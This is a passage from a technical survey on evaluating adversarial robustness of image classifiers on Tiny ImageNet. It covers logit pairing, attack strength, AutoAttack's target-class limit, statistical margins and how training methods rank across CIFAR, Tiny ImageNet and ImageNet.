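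The study can't separate the effect of class count from that of image size, because ImageNet has both more classes and larger images than CIFAR. The way the attacks search probably matters as well. SimBA changes an image in steps of fixed size, and one step alters a larger share of a 32-pixel image than of a 224-pixel one, which would raise its noise score on CIFAR regardless of the number of classes. HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack start from a heavily altered image and work back towards the original. With a limited number of iterations, they may stop further from the original on ImageNet, where they have 150,528 values to adjust. Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 would avoid these problems because their images are the same size, but the paper bases its conclusion about class count on comparing CIFAR with ImageNet.

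### Evidence from Tiny ImageNet itself

Some of the most direct evidence on Tiny ImageNet comes from how networks train. Hu and colleagues started from a method whose loss mainly pushes back the wrong class closest to overtaking the true one, and they tracked which class that was for each training image. During the first 100 passes over the data, it changed from one pass to the next for more than 30% of Tiny ImageNet images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10, as the loss pushed one class back and another became the closest.

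The researchers replaced the loss with one that penalises all the wrong classes at once, by adding to each wrong class's score the most it could gain on the true class within the attack budget. Compared with the standard cross-entropy loss, this changed certified accuracy by −0.1 points on CIFAR-10, +2.7 on CIFAR-100 and +3.7 on Tiny ImageNet, but it lowered clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by 2.4 points. Resolution is a less likely cause of the differences between datasets, because the researchers had adjusted the first layer so that the rest of the network received inputs of the same size on all three. A training method developed on ten classes can evidently have a weakness that appears only with a hundred or more.

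Hu and colleagues also observe that certified accuracy on 200 ImageNet classes is close to their result on Tiny ImageNet, and suggest that class count may largely determine the score. The agreement is partly luck, because two other differences between the tests push the score in opposite directions. Their Tiny ImageNet budget allows an average change per colour value about half as large as their ImageNet budget does, which raises the score, while Tiny ImageNet has fewer training images per class, which lowers it.

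None of these experiments varied the number of classes on Tiny ImageNet, so they don't show how much robust accuracy an adversarially trained network would gain at 64 pixels and 8/255 if it had only 20 or 50 of the 200 classes to separate, with 500 images for each. At the speed You and Lee report, ten-step training on 20, 50, 100 and all 200 classes would take a total of about 21 hours on a single consumer graphics card. Repeating the smaller runs with closely related classes and with very different ones would show how much of the effect comes from similarity between classes. The evaluation would also need an attack that searches all the wrong classes, since AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only a limited number of them.

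## Do the usual tests measure Tiny ImageNet defences correctly?

In 2018, researchers used a common version of PGD to attack a Tiny ImageNet network defended with logit pairing, and measured a robust accuracy of 31.8%. When they used more steps and more starting points at the same perturbation budget, robust accuracy fell to 3.6%. The first measurement was therefore off by 28 points, which is larger than almost any real difference between two defences.

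### Logit pairing

Logits are the raw scores that a network gives each class before it turns them into probabilities. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give a clean image and its altered copy the same label, but not that the two pictures are nearly identical. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty for any difference between the two sets of logits. For a batch of $m$ images $x_i$ with altered copies $\tilde{x}_i$, the network minimises

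$$J + \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(f(x_i), f(\tilde{x}_i)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the adversarial training loss, $D$ is the L2 loss between the logits, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. The penalty resembles the second term of TRADES. However, TRADES searches for the altered image that shifts the output most, while Kannan and colleagues used images altered to push the network towards a particular wrong class.

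They also proposed two methods that need less computation and no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing trains the model to give similar logits to random pairs of clean images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits.

On full ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues claimed to have raised robust accuracy from 1.5%, the result for an older defence, to 27.9%. Their own adversarial training without the penalty reached 3.9%. All these results are for targeted attacks with an L-infinity budget of up to 16/255 and no more than ten steps of at most 2/255 each. Such an attack cannot search the whole budget of 16/255, because ten steps move each colour value by at most 20/255, while the allowed range is 32/255, from 16/255 below the original value to 16/255 above it.

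Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, re-tested an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Under an attack of up to 1,000 PGD steps, its robust accuracy was 0.6%, and it predicted the attacker's chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said that their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released. The re-test therefore did not directly check the published 27.9%.

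Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) ran the re-test on Tiny ImageNet in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They tested nine ResNet-50 networks. Kannan and colleagues had pretrained one on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on Tiny ImageNet with logit pairing, and Mosbach's group trained the other eight from scratch. They ran every attack on 1,000 random images, with a budget of 16/255 and a random target class. The weak attack took 10 steps of 2/255, and the stronger ones took 400 steps of 4/255.

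| Training | Clean accuracy | 10 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Clean logit pairing | 48.5% | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 49.4% | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 53.5% | 17.2% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| The same, pretrained on ImageNet | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half adversarial examples | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
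| Half adversarial, with logit pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| All adversarial examples | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| All adversarial, with logit pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The weak attack also ranked the defences incorrectly. The pretrained network came first under the weak attack but fifth under the strongest one, behind every network that used ordinary adversarial training. A weak test may therefore fail to identify the better of two defences on Tiny ImageNet, and so mislead readers about which is better on ImageNet even if the true ranking carries over.

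Logit pairing seemed to help when half of the training images were adversarial, raising robust accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5%. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether this was real robustness or the attack was still failing on some images. When all the training images were adversarial, the gain was 0.2 points, or two images out of 1,000, and clean accuracy dropped by 4.2 points.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, a network trained with logit pairing but without the usual adversarial training kept 10.7% robust accuracy under the strongest attack, more than the 7.3% of a network trained on an equal mix of clean and adversarial examples. The same method kept 0.8% on Tiny ImageNet, even though the attack there was targeted, which makes the attacker's task harder.

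### How a weak attack misses adversarial examples

PGD uses only the slope of the loss at its current position. If the loss rises smoothly towards an adversarial example, following the slope leads there. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that logit pairing can create many small peaks. An attack with short steps climbs the nearest peak and gets stuck. The evaluator then counts the image as robust, even though other images within the perturbation budget may still fool the network.

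Longer steps can carry the attack past a small peak, and restarts let it begin from a different point. If a single random start has a 2% chance of success on some image, the chance that at least one of 100 independent starts succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%. Increasing the number of starts from one to 10,000 lowered the robust accuracy of the MNIST network with clean logit pairing from 29.1% to 4.1%.

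Engstrom and colleagues also found that the logit-pairing network had a bumpier loss surface than an ordinary network around some ImageNet images. Attacks on it needed more steps, but at 16/255 both networks' accuracy fell to almost zero.

A gradient attack can also fail when a network gives the true class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that PGD barely worked on one defended CIFAR-10 network until they divided all its logits by a constant. Dividing the logits doesn't change any of the network's predictions, so it cannot have made the network less robust.

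Evaluators can look for these failures by adding attack steps and restarts until robust accuracy stops falling, though a different attack might still lower it further. Detectors need the same care, because a weak attack can make them seem more effective than they are too.

### A defence that attacks its own input

Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, claim a much larger gain on Tiny ImageNet. At an L-infinity budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), they report 48.8% clean accuracy and 40.2% robust accuracy for their defence. Adversarial training with the same type of network reached 42.7% and 17.3%, and TRADES reached 40.6% and 17.7%. By these figures, attacks flipped 18% of the defence's correct answers, compared with 59% for adversarial training.

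Their defence attacks each picture before the main network classifies it, both during training and on new pictures. It adds random noise and then takes several PGD steps towards the class to which a small second network gives the lowest probability. Each colour value may change by up to 0.2, or 51/255, so the change is easy to see.

An outside attacker now has to work out how a small change to the original picture affects the treated one. This is hard because the treatment uses only the sign of each gradient, which leaves no useful slope to follow, and because a tiny change at the start can lead to a very different result. Xiao and Zheng tried several ways around this, mostly on CIFAR-10, but none was very effective. They replaced the sign with smooth functions, averaged gradients over 500 random starts, trained a network to imitate the treatment, and used attacks that only query the network.

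Some of Xiao and Zheng's results still suggest that adversarial examples exist and the attacks missed them. The smooth replacement worked when the treatment had one or two steps, but hardly at all when it had more than five, because its errors build up with each step. The extra steps may only have made the gradient harder to estimate. To check this, Xiao and Zheng made adversarial examples for a version with few steps and tried them on versions with more. Most did not transfer to versions with five or more steps, which is some evidence that the extra steps do more than hide the gradient.

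The most successful attack on Tiny ImageNet transferred adversarial images made on a separate network, without using the defended network's gradients. It reduced robust accuracy to 40.2%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 47.9%. A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so a good white-box test should never do worse than a black-box one.

In *RobustBench* (2021), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues described the same warning sign in a different CIFAR-10 defence. Its creators had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack measured 18.5%. AutoAttack's black-box part did more than 10 points better than its white-box parts, and running the black-box attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered the figure to 7.4%. Xiao and Zheng's 40.2% is therefore weak evidence of a real advantage over adversarial training, though their defence might not fall as far.

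### Nine wrong classes out of 199

AutoAttack makes it harder for evaluators to use a weak attack by accident. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published deterministic networks and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. It was 5.1 and 9.2 points for the two CIFAR-100 networks, and 5.8 points for the ImageNet network with an L-infinity budget. The study did not include Tiny ImageNet.

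Two of AutoAttack's four parts are targeted: the second version of PGD and the minimal-change attack FAB. Each tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image, one at a time, for 100 steps each. For a target class $t$, the PGD version maximises

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)},$$

where $z_y$ and $z_t$ are the logits of the true and target classes, and $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest logit. The top of the fraction makes the target class overtake the true one. The bottom cancels any rescaling of the logits, which avoids the rounding problem described above.

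Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leave out 190 of the 199 wrong classes on Tiny ImageNet. None of the attacks targets those 190 classes, though the other version of PGD and the black-box Square Attack can still move an image into one of them because they have no target.

Croce and Hein fixed the number of targets to keep the computation manageable. Untargeted FAB needs a separate gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much time and memory with 100 classes or more. Nine targeted runs of a PGD attack also worked better than its untargeted form, by 3.2 and 1.3 points on the two CIFAR-100 networks and 4.3 points on the ImageNet one.

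Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much a better choice of nine targets helps. A lower-scoring class can be nearer than a higher-scoring one if it gains on the correct class faster as the image changes. They calculated the approximate boundary distance $d_j$, defined in the discussion of margins, for the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes, then ran targeted PGD on the nine nearest. On two ImageNet images that AutoAttack had failed to break, the target classes that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

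Overall, robust accuracy fell by only 0 to 0.07 points on four CIFAR-100 networks and 0.02 to 0.06 points on five ImageNet networks. This amounts to at most seven additional misclassified images out of 10,000 on CIFAR-100 and three out of 5,000 on ImageNet. Considering all 1,000 ImageNet classes as candidates instead of 100 made no difference on the one network tested this way.

Tiny ImageNet has more classes than CIFAR-100 and fewer than ImageNet, so the effect there is probably also below 0.1 points for similar networks. But Melamed and colleagues attacked only nine classes per image, and all their networks were among the best on the public leaderboard. A defence that lowers the score of a nearby class without moving its boundary further away could gain more from the nine-class limit.

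Evaluators could settle this on Tiny ImageNet by running a targeted attack towards every wrong class. If 1,700 of the 10,000 images survive AutoAttack, taking 100 steps towards each of the 199 wrong classes requires about 34 million gradient computations. The ten-step training run by You and Lee on Tiny ImageNet needs about 110 million and took 11.3 hours, so this search should take around three and a half hours on the same graphics card.

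### Different images and no shared leaderboard

In 2021, RobustBench had leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but not for Tiny ImageNet. Its organisers, Croce and colleagues, fix the budget, rerun AutoAttack and ask for the trained network, so they can catch many mistakes in a paper's own evaluation. They exclude defences that give random answers or run an optimisation on each input, because no standard attack tests these reliably. Xiao and Zheng's defence does both, so it would not have qualified for a Tiny ImageNet leaderboard had one existed.

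Without common rules, researchers choose their own test images. Mosbach and colleagues used 1,000, and the two black-box attack papers that followed the 2018 contest used 2,000. *AdvFoolGen* (2020), another attack paper, reports results on the validation images. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024), a paper on altering training images so that networks learn little from them, describes a test set with 100 images per class. The usual number is 50, so it is unclear which images it refers to.

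Cropping can also change the test. A 56 by 56 crop keeps 77% of a Tiny ImageNet picture's pixels and may cut off part of the object. It also gives an L-infinity attacker fewer pixels to change and concentrates a fixed L2 budget on those that remain.

Because the test labels are secret, researchers may use the validation images both to choose a network and to report its score. Many save a copy of the network after each pass over the training data and keep the one with the highest robust accuracy. That score is partly due to luck, so it tends to overstate the copy's true accuracy. If ten copies all had a true robust accuracy of 17% and chance affected each score independently, the best score on 10,000 images would be about 0.6 points too high on average. The real bias should be smaller, because copies from one training run mostly succeed and fail on the same images. Researchers can avoid it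 by holding out some of the 100,000 training images and using those to choose the copy.

### How large a gain has to be

Even with a perfect attack, a score depends on which images happen to be in the test set. For robust accuracy $R$ measured on $n$ random images, the 95% interval is about

$$R \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}.$$

For an accuracy of 17%, the 95% sampling margin is 0.7 points either way on 10,000 images and 1.9 points on 1,500. Many claimed gains are smaller than one point, including several from 2026. In Xiao and Zheng's comparison on Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training, TRADES and a third method scored 17.3%, 17.7% and 17.5%, so their order could easily change on new images.

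Comparing two defences image by image gives a more precise answer. Some images are easy enough for both defences and some are too hard for either, and neither kind affects the difference between their scores. Let $b$ be the share of images on which only the first defence survives, and $c$ the share on which only the second does. The difference is $b - c$, and its 95% interval is

$$(b-c) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

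For example, if one defence survives on 17.7% of images, another on 17.0%, and both on the same 15.0%, then $b$ is 2.7% and $c$ is 2.0%. The table shows the margin of error in percentage points for different numbers of test images.

| Test images | One score of 17% | Difference, separate test images | Difference, same test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±0.7 | ±1.0 | ±0.4 |
| 5,000 | ±1.0 | ±1.5 | ±0.6 |
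| 2,000 | ±1.6 | ±2.3 | ±0.9 |
| 1,500 | ±1.9 | ±2.7 | ±1.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.3 | ±3.3 | ±1.3 |

The paired comparison can detect the 0.7-point gain with all 10,000 validation images, but not with 1,500. Papers usually report only the two totals, which are not enough to work out $b$ and $c$, so authors would need to publish the result for each image. Even those results would not show that the 0.2-point gain from logit pairing is more than chance. If the two networks disagreed on only two of the 1,000 images, both disagreements would still favour the same network half the time by chance.

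A paired comparison of two networks does not show which training method is better. Training starts from random weights, shuffles the images and often adds random noise, so the same method produces a different network each time. Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, found that stronger adversarial training leaves more test images close to a class boundary. A small difference between two training runs could change the predicted class of many of those images.

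Researchers can measure this variation by repeating the training. Suppose each method's robust accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With one run per method, the difference between the two methods has a margin of error of about 0.8 points from this variation alone, however many test images there are. With five runs each, the margin falls to about 0.4 points, or somewhat more if the researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from so few runs. At You and Lee's speed, ten runs of ten-step training on Tiny ImageNet would take less than five days on one graphics card.

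## How adversarial training compares across CIFAR, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet

Adversarial training is the usual defence in papers that report Tiny ImageNet results. It looks for network weights $\theta$ that solve a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on one image within the budget. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the average of that loss over the training images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it for each batch of images, usually with ten steps of PGD, and then update the weights. Below, "PGD training" refers to this plain version.

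TRADES, which won the defence track of the 2018 contest, instead trains on a loss with two terms. The first measures the network's error on the clean image, and the second, weighted by $1/\lambda$, measures the largest shift in the network's output that an attacker can cause. Only the first uses the true label. MART, another common method, gives extra weight to images the network misclassifies.

### The same methods on three datasets

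Three recent papers trained the same methods on both CIFAR datasets and Tiny ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 8/255: *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026), and the paper by You and Lee. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

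| Paper | Network | Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and Lee | ResNet-18 | PGD | 81.5 / 48.3 | 55.5 / 24.2 | 43.2 / 17.4 |
| | | TRADES | 82.1 / 50.2 | 57.7 / 25.1 | 46.7 / 16.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.9 / 46.7 | 56.6 / 25.0 | 46.3 / 17.1 |
| | | TRADES | 79.7 / 47.6 | 55.4 / 24.5 | 46.8 / 16.6 |
| | | MART | 77.9 / 46.7 | 49.8 / 25.0 | 39.7 / 17.2 |
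| | WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | 87.5 / 51.0 | 60.0 / 27.3 | 47.8 / 20.0 |
| | | TRADES | 85.4 / 51.9 | 59.5 / 27.7 | 51.1 / 20.0 |
| | | MART | 82.8 / 50.9 | 56.8 / 28.0 | 45.6 / 21.1 |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | ResNet-18 | PGD | 85.0 / 44.3 | 59.3 / 21.3 | 50.3 / 16.4 |
| | | TRADES | 84.0 / 47.0 | 59.0 / 23.1 | 50.0 / 14.8 |
| | | MART | 81.9 / 45.9 | 57.9 / 22.2 | 48.1 / 16.9 |
| | WideResNet-34-10 | PGD | 87.6 / 48.2 | 62.7 / 23.7 | 52.8 / 18.8 |
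| | | TRADES | 86.4 / 49.3 | 61.9 / 25.5 | 54.0 / 18.2 |
| | | MART | 86.8 / 48.5 | 61.4 / 24.0 | 52.1 / 19.3 |

You and Lee's Tiny ImageNet network is PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18. The other two papers kept the same type of network throughout.

Robust accuracy falls by about half from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, then by a further fifth to a third on Tiny ImageNet. Results for the same method also vary between papers. For PGD training with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, different papers report robust accuracies of 44.3%, 46.7% and 48.3%. This four-point range is larger than the gain claimed for most new methods, so a new method should be compared only with the baselines in its own paper.

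The number of classes could account for most of the fall in scores from CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of ImageNet classes from 100 to 200, certified accuracy fell to 74% of its earlier value. Multiplying each CIFAR-100 score in the table by 0.74 predicts the Tiny ImageNet score to within about 2.3 points in all 14 rows, and the predictions are 0.4 points too high on average. Resolution may still matter, because larger images give the network more detail but also give the attacker more values to change, and the two effects may roughly cancel.

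### Hard images or successful attacks

Trained with TRADES on Tiny ImageNet, You and Lee's network has a clean accuracy of 46.7% and a robust accuracy of 16.3% under AutoAttack. The attack therefore makes the network get wrong 65% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 39% on CIFAR-10.

Lower clean accuracy and more successful attacks contribute almost equally to the gap in robust accuracy between CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is 57% of its CIFAR-10 value, and so is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. The change in clean accuracy alone would have reduced robust accuracy from 50.2% to 28.5%, and the change in attack success rate alone would have reduced it to 28.7%.

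Part of the lower clean accuracy comes from the harder task and part from adversarial training. You and Lee also trained the same networks without a defence, so the two effects can be separated.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 94.6% | 76.9% | 63.3% |
| Clean accuracy with TRADES, relative to ordinary training | 87% | 75% | 74% |
| Share of correct answers that survive AutoAttack | 61% | 43% | 35% |
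| Robust accuracy (the product of the three) | 50.2% | 25.1% | 16.3% |

In proportional terms, the attack accounts for half of the fall in robust accuracy from CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet, the harder task for a little over a third, and the clean accuracy lost by training with TRADES for the remaining seventh. The proportional loss of clean accuracy is almost the same on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

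The training method affects how much of the drop in robust accuracy from CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet comes from lower clean accuracy and how much from successful attacks. In Wang and colleagues' results for MART with a ResNet-18, clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is 51% of its CIFAR-10 value, while the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack is 72% of its CIFAR-10 value. Most of the drop in this case comes from images that the network gets wrong without an attack.

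### Why ImageNet scores are higher

ImageNet has five times as many classes as Tiny ImageNet, yet its published robust accuracies are much higher. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists AutoAttack accuracies for four high-performing classifiers, ranging from 42.2% for a ResNet-101 with 45 million parameters to 62.3% for Swin-L, a transformer with 197 million. The scores come from 1,000 images, so each has a margin of error of about three points.

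All four scores use a budget of 4/255, half the usual budget on the smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10, You and Lee showed how much the budget matters by training and testing a ResNet-18 at four budgets, once with PGD and once with FGSM-RS, a single-step method that starts from a random point within the budget.

| Budget | PGD, clean / robust | FGSM-RS, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 89.0% / 68.0% | 89.5% / 67.4% |
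| 8/255 | 81.2% / 48.4% | 84.3% / 43.3% |
| 12/255 | 73.4% / 34.8% | 81.5% / 25.8% |
| 16/255 | 67.7% / 24.5% | 81.2% / 12.9% |

Halving the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 4/255 raises a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD by almost 20 points. At 4/255, it therefore has higher robust accuracy than Swin-L on ImageNet, even though Swin-L has about 18 times as many parameters. ImageNet is still the harder dataset when the budgets are equal.

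You and Lee did not vary the budget on Tiny ImageNet. If robust accuracy there rose in the same proportion, PGD training at 4/255 would score about 25%. The real figure may be somewhat higher, because there are more flipped answers for a smaller budget to restore, but it would probably still be well below the ImageNet scores.

Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B network on ImageNet at 4/255, and it kept 30.4% robust accuracy at 8/255. Wang and colleagues' best Tiny ImageNet network reached 22.1% at 8/255, even though they had trained it for that budget. The halved ImageNet budget therefore explains only part of the gap in robust accuracy between the two datasets.

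Network size explains less than it seems to. Singh and colleagues' smaller ConvNeXt-T has 28.6 million parameters, while WideResNet-34-10, which scored 18% to 19% on Tiny ImageNet, has 46.2 million. The wide networks in the main table scored only 2.4 to 3.9 points higher than ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet.

The training recipe matters more. Singh and colleagues first trained ConvNeXt-T from random weights for 50 passes over ImageNet, with random crops as the only augmentation, and reached 37.1% robust accuracy at 4/255. Starting from a network with ordinary ImageNet training raised this to 41.6%. Adding heavy augmentation, such as blending two photographs into one, raised it to 46.5%, and training for 300 passes raised it to 48.6%, a total gain of 11.5 points without any new photographs.

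But even the first of these scores, 37.1%, is well above the rough 25% estimate for Tiny ImageNet. ImageNet's much larger training set is the most likely reason, though higher resolution and better network design may also contribute. Adversarial training on a version of Tiny ImageNet with full-sized images, like the one Laermann and colleagues built, would show how much resolution matters.

### Whether the ranking carries over

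A ranking could carry over even though the scores differ this much. One way to check is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two datasets put the methods in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For $n$ methods, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The table gives correlations calculated from the AutoAttack scores in four papers, including the one by Zhao and colleagues. AutoAttack is the better basis for ranking defences because weaker attacks can exaggerate the differences between them. On CIFAR-10, for example, Zhao and colleagues' method beats the earlier TDAT by 4.1 points under ten-step PGD but by only 0.02 under AutoAttack.

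| Paper and network | Methods | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 6 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 6 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| You and Lee, ResNet-18 | 12 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Zhao and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 11 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Gonçalves and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 9 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

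The row for You and Lee leaves out the versions with their own loss. The row for Gonçalves and colleagues covers PGD training alone and with eight add-on modules.

All the correlations are positive, and CIFAR-100 predicts the Tiny ImageNet order better than CIFAR-10 does in four of the five rows. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, but like Tiny ImageNet, CIFAR-100 has many classes and 500 training images per class. These similarities seem to matter more than resolution for how methods rank.

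The high correlations come partly from methods that do badly on every dataset. Among close competitors, the ranking is much less certain. Wang and colleagues' six methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 score between 46.7% and 47.9%, while the standard deviation over three training runs is 0.2 to 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues also report their gains as relative percentages, which make the same gain look larger when scores are low. Their 5.09% improvement on Tiny ImageNet is 1.05 percentage points.

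Some of the published figures may also contain copying errors. On Tiny ImageNet, You and Lee report identical accuracies, to two decimal places, for their loss combined with N-FGSM and with ELLE-A, another single-step method. In Gonçalves and colleagues' CIFAR results, one module has identical accuracies under two training methods. Neither duplication affects the correlations above.

TRADES changes rank most consistently across the datasets. The two papers from 2026 and You and Lee's paper compare it with PGD training five times. On CIFAR-10, TRADES has higher robust accuracy in all five comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.7 points, and on CIFAR-100 it does in four of the five. On Tiny ImageNet, its robust accuracy is lower in four, by 0.5 to 1.6 points, and higher in the fifth by 0.02 points.

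TRADES may rank lower on Tiny ImageNet because the second term of its loss doesn't use the label. On Tiny ImageNet, the network's prediction on the clean image is often wrong or uncertain, so training it to make the same prediction on the altered image does little good. Two other methods in You and Lee's comparison, GAT and NuAT, also don't apply the usual classification loss directly to altered images. TRADES falls from 1st of 12 on CIFAR-10 to 7th on Tiny ImageNet, GAT from 4th to 10th, and NuAT from 6th to 8th. GAT also falls in Zhao and colleagues' tests, from 6th to last of 11.

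You and Lee's own loss is useful evidence here because it penalises shifts in the output but still uses the label. For an altered image $x + \delta$, it is

$$\ell(f(x)) + \big(f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big)^{T} \nabla_f \ell(f(x)) + \tfrac{1}{4} \lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x) \rVert_2^2 .$$

The middle term is positive when the shift in scores raises the loss for the true label, and negative when the shift lowers it. The version that gradually returns to the usual loss raised the robust accuracy of PGD training on Tiny ImageNet from 17.4% to 18.4%, but clean accuracy fell by 2.2 points. This result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. You and Lee used each method's recommended settings, and a weight that suits ten classes may be wrong for 200. Retuning $\lambda$ on Tiny ImageNet would show whether TRADES can catch up.

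None of these four papers trains on ImageNet, so they can't show whether their rankings hold there. Singh and colleagues report that transformers are competitive on ImageNet but hardly work on CIFAR-10, and that some conclusions about training recipes, drawn from CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, failed on the full dataset. For instance, earlier researchers had found that heavy augmentation could make training collapse. Singh and colleagues saw this too when ConvNeXt started from random weights, but the same augmentation helped when it started from weights from ordinary, non-adversarial training.

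The ranking of network types can change even within ImageNet. Singh and colleagues compared ViT-S, a small transformer, with ConvNeXt-T after giving both a convolutional first stage.

| Training, at 4/255 | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, basic augmentation | 34.4% | 37.6% |
| Ordinary training first | 44.3% | 42.2% |
| With heavy augmentation as well | 44.0% | 47.5% |
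| With 300 passes instead of 50 | 48.1% | 49.5% |

The transformer leads only in the second row. Against L2 attacks, which neither network saw in training, it leads by 50.4% to 48.4% after the full recipe. Comparing two network types on Tiny ImageNet, which has a smaller training set and usually a simpler recipe, is therefore weak evidence about which would be more robust on ImageNet.

### Adding training images

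If ImageNet's advantage comes mainly from having more images, extra images should also help on Tiny ImageNet. Wang and colleagues note that comparisons of adversarial training conventionally exclude extra data.

They also analyse a simple model in which each image is a random point from a cloud centred on $\theta^*$ for one class and $-\theta^*$ for the other. The gap between the lower limits on robust error and ordinary error grows with the input dimension $d$ in proportion to $\sqrt{d}/\log d$, and a number of unlabelled images proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ is enough to close it. By that rule, Tiny ImageNet needs twice as many unlabelled images as CIFAR, and full ImageNet seven times as many. Real photographs are far more complicated than this model, so the rule is at best a rough guide.

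Researchers often train on altered copies of existing photographs instead of new ones. Cons-AT, one of the methods in Wang and colleagues' comparison, makes two altered copies of each photograph, attacks both, and trains the network to give similar outputs for them. With ResNet-18, it gained 1.0 point of robust accuracy over PGD training on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on Tiny ImageNet. Copies of one photograph contain less new information than separate photographs would, which may be why the gains are small.

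Another approach is to add synthetic images, which Singh and colleagues list among the additions that have made classifiers more robust, mainly in research on CIFAR-10 and other small datasets. The images can come from a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture.

The meaning of such a gain on Tiny ImageNet depends on the generator's training data. A generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet's 100,000 training images, as in the GenFormer paper, can recombine what those images contain, so any gain comes from making better use of them. A generator trained on all of ImageNet has learned from over a million other photographs, many of them of the same 200 classes, so the classifier benefits indirectly from data that other methods did not use. Those photographs may include some from Tiny ImageNet's validation set. This can still be a good way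 to build a robust classifier, but the result does not belong in a ranking of methods that used only the 100,000 images.

### Overfitting late in training

Robust accuracy on new images can fall late in adversarial training, even while the network keeps improving on its training images. Zhao and colleagues report AutoAttack accuracy for two training passes, the one with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD and the last one. The table shows four of their methods. FGSM-SDI and FGSM-PGI take one attack step from a carefully chosen starting point. LAS-AWP takes ten steps, learns how strongly to attack each image, and perturbs the network's weights during training.

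| Method | CIFAR-10, best and final | CIFAR-100, best and final | Tiny ImageNet, best and final |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 47.7%, 47.5% | 26.1%, 25.7% | 15.5%, 9.3% |
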